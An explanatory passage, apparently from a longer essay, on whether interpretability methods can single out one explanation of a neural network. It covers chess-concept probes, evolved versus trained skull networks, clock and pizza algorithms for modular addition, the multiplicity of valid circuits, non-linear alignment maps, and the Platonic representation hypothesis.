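Chess players value the "bishop pair" because two bishops together can cover squares of both colours. In 2022 McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts like this one in the chess-playing program AlphaZero. They trained simple probes on each layer at many stages of the program's training. The bishop pair was clearest in the middle and later layers, and only after long training. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up the concept by imitating people.

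In 2025, Lomasov and colleagues reported that human concepts became harder to detect in the deeper layers of a strong chess transformer. Those layers might use concepts that people don't have, or they might keep only the information needed to choose a move. A lower probe score would fit either explanation, since a probe can test only for concepts that the researcher has already thought of.

Evidence from interventions can be ambiguous too. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study of a chess transformer with 270 million weights, examines pinned pieces, which can't legally move because they shield their own king. A linear probe recognised pins much better than probes given only the bitboards or an untrained network. Changing the activations along the direction for "pinned" also changed the network's evaluation of the position, which would normally count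 as evidence that the network uses the concept. But a control that used a direction for a broader geometric concept cast doubt on whether the effect was specific to pins.

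## When several explanations fit the same network

The study of pinned pieces was inconclusive even though its researchers could read and change every activation in the network. Other researchers have had the same trouble with far simpler networks, including some that only add two numbers or compare two bits. But looking inside a network does settle some questions, and the clearest example is a pair of networks that draw the same picture.

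### Two ways to draw a skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next generation by randomly altering the small networks that drew them. Each network takes a point's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture. One picture people discovered this way is a skull whose left and right halves nearly mirror each other.

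Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the skull network with one that learned the same picture by conventional training. They first rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes. Then they built a second network with the same design but random weights, and trained it to return the right colour at each point. Its skull looks identical to the original.

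The points of the picture are the only inputs, so the skull shows each network's output for every input. Each unit inside a network also has a value at every point, so Kumar and colleagues could draw a picture for each unit as well.

In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetrical from an early layer onward, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. A single unit can produce this kind of symmetry by computing a bell-shaped function such as e^(−*x*²). Its value is 0.78 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so any later unit that depends on *x* only through this one gives the same output on both sides. In the trained network, the pictures look like an irregular patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the output layer.

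Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time across a range of values and redrew the skull. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they tried distorted the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a face. They picked the printed examples to show each network at its best, but they also published all the others.

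The evolved network has a "unified factored representation", which contains each regularity once and keeps separate features separate. The trained network has a "fractured entangled representation", in which different calculations handle the left and right sides and a change to one feature disturbs others. No test of the outputs could have revealed this difference, because the two networks return practically the same colour at every point.

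### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have fractured representations too. There are several reasons to be careful about this.

The network was trained on the whole of a single picture, so it never had to predict the colour of a point from the matching point on the other side. Handling the two sides separately was therefore no disadvantage. A language model has to handle sentences that weren't in its training data, and reusing one calculation in many places should help it do this.

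People chose the evolved network's ancestors over many generations, and a network was more likely to have descendants that someone liked if small changes to it produced recognisable pictures. This may explain the useful weights. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from optimising for one fixed target, and they expect other training methods to have it as well. They don't argue that breeding is a better way to train networks.

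Another objection is that the trained network might be orderly, but in combinations of units that nobody drew. Othello-GPT's board also looked complicated until Nanda tried the labels "mine" and "theirs". Kumar and colleagues checked by drawing the combinations that varied most and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still lost its shape, while the evolved one changed in sensible ways. This makes the objection less likely to be right, although they could try only some of the possible combinations.

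Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is thin. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They conclude that it used different methods for stationery and for animals, but it might have used the same method for both and misread a number. They acknowledge that such errors become rarer in newer models, but reply that a fracture can remain when the errors are gone, as it does in the skull example. That's true, but then only examining the internals of the newer models could support the claim.

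Thomas (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory alone in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*. He argues that a network trained only to predict accurately is free to re-encode its hidden variables in fractured ways.

### Adding on a clock face

An earlier case involves modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a clock that number is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that networks of slightly different designs use different methods.

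Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, each number is 30° further round than the one before, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

The first method, the "clock", adds the angles. Here 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, and that is where 1 is. The network has the coordinates of the two points and not their angles, so it has to use the formulas

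cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α × cos β + cos α × sin β

These require multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which a transformer's attention heads can do.

The second method, the "pizza", takes the point halfway between the two numbers. Here are three pairs that add up to 1, with the angles measured in the same way and the circle's radius set to 1:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
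|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |

All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, at 15° in one direction and 195° in the other. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, like picking a slice of pizza. It can do this without multiplying the inputs, using only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily.

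The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close. The networks use several circles to get around this, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

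Networks that use these two methods can give the same answers, but they differ in how strongly they favour them. The network gives every possible answer *c* a score. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for *a* + *b* on one circle are

clock score = cos(*w* × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w* × (*a* − *b*) / 2)| × cos(*w* × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

For the correct answer, the last factor is 1, so the clock score is the same for every pair. The pizza score equals the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is 0.97 for 0 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3.

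Zhong and colleagues found that the scores depended on the distance between the numbers in a transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores on each circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. In a standard transformer, the scores depended much less on this distance.

### One method or two

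In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the clock and the pizza as two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows the answer to a rough group of numbers, and a few circles together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search in the same order but store their lists differently.

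Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They collected all the units that respond to one circle in the layer after attention, and plotted their combined inputs for every pair of numbers. The points would lie on the edge of a circle if the network added angles, and would fill a disc if it took midpoints. They found a disc in both kinds of transformer, including a "clock" network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of trained networks, they still detected a small statistical difference between the two kinds.

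The clock and the pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail the description includes, so McCracken and colleagues can be right without Zhong and colleagues being wrong. But whether a particular network forms a disc or a circle is a matter of fact, and two groups with full access to the same network have named different algorithms for it.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

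More study may show which explanation of that network is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards could ever single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and check them by computer.

Their main example computes the exclusive-or of two bits. There is more than one way to build this from simpler steps. Here is a small made-up network that does it:

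```
inputs     first layer     second layer     output
A  B       u   v   w       o   n            o − n
0  0       0   0   0       0   0              0
1  0       1   0   0       1   0              1
0  1       0   1   0       1   0              1
1  1       0   0   1       1   1              0
```

The first layer computes *u* = *A* − *B*, *v* = *B* − *A* and *w* = *A* + *B* − 1, and replaces negative results with zero. The second layer computes *o* = *u* + *v* + *w* and *n* = *w*. An output above 0.5 counts as 1.

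Someone who studies the first layer could say that *u* means "A but not B", *v* means "B but not A", and the network outputs 1 if either is true. Someone who studies the second layer could say that *o* means "A or B", *n* means "A and B", and the network outputs 1 if the first is true and the second isn't.

Researchers usually test such explanations with a swap. They run the network on one input, replace a unit's value with its value from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, putting *u* = 1 from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 0) makes *o* = 1 and *n* = 0 in the second layer, and the output is 1, as the first explanation predicts. Putting *n* = 1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) changes the output to 0, as the second explanation predicts. Both explanations pass every possible swap of their own units.

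Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, and searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Parts first.** They looked for every circuit (a part of the network) that still computes exclusive-or when everything else is gone, and found 85. Then they looked for ways to label the units in each circuit as logic gates. A unit can have more than one possible label. If its value is *A* + *B*, for instance, it works as "or" if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and as "and" if only 2 does. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.
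- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for groups of units that could stand for their intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed the swap tests perfectly, and both algorithms were among them.

They then repeated the search on networks of other sizes that had learned various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

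These counts overstate the disagreement, because many of the explanations are very similar. Two circuits count separately even if the only difference is an extra unit that has no effect. The two explanations of the made-up network don't really conflict either, since the first layer computes a result and the second re-encodes it. Méloux and colleagues would still call them incompatible, because they name different algorithms for the same behaviour. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations down to one.

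A larger network might have fewer valid explanations if it had to learn more tasks. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this in networks trained on several gates at once, where the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. But making the network larger wasn't enough. When they trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

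### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the swap tests so far, each step of the algorithm had its own units. Real networks often spread a fact over many units, so researchers look for a map that converts the activations into new variables. They swap one of these variables, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which compute each new variable as a weighted sum of activations, as the probes for Othello-GPT do.

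Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network if five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Every input leaves different activations in every layer, so no information about it is lost.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
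4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The proof works because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. By the second condition, the activations identify the input, so the map can compute what the algorithm would do with it. By the third, some activations make the network give the algorithm's answer, and the map can use those. Because the map does the computing, it is as uninformative as the table that let a rock play Belle's game.

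Such a map might exist in theory and still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm they tested checks the order of the names, then picks the right one. With a non-linear map, it passed 100% of the swap tests on language models with random weights, which can't complete the sentences.

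The results were more informative with a linear map. One model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful non-linear map gave nearly perfect results before, during and after this, but the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues recommend allowing only linear maps if there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant facts linearly. But some networks seem to encode some facts in other ways, which a linear map would miss. The researchers call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

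A better safeguard may be to test the map on unfamiliar cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map with one set of names and tested it with another. It did badly, apparently because it had memorised facts about the names. A map that has captured how a network handles sentences should work with any names. Researchers can also try the same map on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with their probes.

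### Comparing networks without explaining them

It may be easier to tell whether two networks work in the same way than to say what that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test based on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They can't check every network, so they compare samples:

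1. They make altered versions of both networks by changing parts that don't affect the task. Each version should still work in the same way as its original.
2. They check whether a version of the first network resembles another version of the first more closely than it resembles a version of the second. They do the same for the second network.
3. They repeat this many times and turn the results into a score. If the versions resemble their own relatives more closely only half the time, which is what chance would give, the score is 1. If they always do, it is 0.

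To measure resemblance, Sun and Toneva check how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's.

They first tried the test on networks they had written by hand, so they knew which method each one used. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sort the list and check the result, and two count the numbers to detect duplicates. They made 100 versions of each method. Networks that used the same method scored high when compared with each other. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with counting methods. The score therefore seems to reflect how closely related two methods are.

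They also tested language models on sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. If that holds up, someone could study a small Pythia model and apply the findings to one many times its size.

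The earlier problem still partly affects this test. Sun and Toneva used circuits that other researchers had found to decide which parts of a real model they could alter without affecting the task. Méloux and colleagues showed that a network can contain many valid circuits, so choosing a different one might lead to a different score. Two of the Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, for reasons that aren't clear.

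### The case for convergence

The skull networks suggest that training can lead to very different encodings of the same thing. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks tend to converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when their designs, training data and goals differ. The name comes from Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows of a truer reality.

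Researchers can compare networks by which items each one represents similarly. Given 1,024 pictures with captions, a researcher finds the ten pictures whose activations in a vision network are closest to those of each picture, and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language network. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pictures.

Huh and colleagues measured 78 vision networks in this way, using pictures only. The networks that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision networks, although it had not been trained on pictures.

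One reason Huh and colleagues give for convergence is that fewer encodings work well for many tasks than for a few, so the choice narrows as a network learns more. Another is that a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to reach the best encoding. The first reason fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that learning several gates reduces the number of explanations. It also explains why the skull might be a special case, since that network had only one picture to learn. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is limited because different sources carry different information. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

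Later tests have weakened the hypothesis without overturning it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the networks aren't really similar. When a test uses only about a thousand items and each item has thousands of activations, unrelated patterns partly match by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

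To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and measured the similarity again. Repeating this many times showed how high a score could get by luck, and only the excess counted. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks:

| Measure | What it compares | Link with language ability before correction | After correction |
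|---|---|---|---|
| linear CKA | the overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| shared neighbours | the ten closest items | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would mean that similarity always rises with ability. The trend in the overall pattern mostly disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours survived. Chance doesn't explain this, because two unrelated networks would have only about 1% of their neighbours in common (10 in 1,023). Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

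*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that networks with random weights were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). Part of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world. The paper suggests that language models encode their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently.

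Even a perfect score would leave much of the encoding undetermined. Two chess programs might differ only in whether they number the squares from a1 or from a8. Reading their memory takes different rules, but these measures would rate them as identical because any two positions are equally far apart in both programs' memories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity also can't determine what a representation is about, because a network's response may track several things that always occur together in the data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers who accept the convergence haven't agreed on what the networks are converging to.

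The skull networks would also be hard to tell apart if a researcher compared only their output layers. They differed in how the computation is divided among their units, so capable networks can represent the same pictures as similar and still have fractured representations.

### Whether one explanation is needed

Some researchers think the search for a single correct explanation is a mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates pragmatic interpretability, which aims at useful interventions, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism. It lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the open problems.

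Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatic view seriously, although their own results raised the problem. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with forces or with energies. Both give the same predictions, and few physicists worry about which is true. If two explanations of a network predict its behaviour equally well and are equally useful for controlling it, the choice between them may matter just as little.

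They give an example of how this can settle an argument. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and others warned that an intervention may work by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and so mislead researchers about the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that the resulting explanation still predicts what the intervention will do. Both can be right, because someone who only wants to change the output can use the explanation, while someone who wants to know what the network does without the intervention should be wary of it.

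The weak point of the pragmatic view is the phrase "equally well", because two explanations can agree on every test so far and differ on the next. The map that had memorised names looked perfect until the names changed. The two skull networks produce the same picture, but a description of one would be no use for opening the skull's mouth in the other. Developers who rely on an explanation to predict how a language model will act in new situations need it to hold in cases they haven't tested.

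If two explanations agreed about every input and every possible change to the network, Anderson would have called the remaining difference almost meaningless. The explanations that researchers compare rarely agree that fully, because each covers only some of the units. In the made-up network for exclusive-or, suppose that a fault fixes *n* at 0. The explanation based on *o* and *n* correctly predicts that the network will now answer 1 when both inputs are 1. The explanation based on *u* and *v* doesn't include *n*, so it can't predict this change. If the fault fixes *u* at 0 instead, only the explanation based on *u* and *v* predicts the result, so an engineer who has to deal with both faults needs both explanations.
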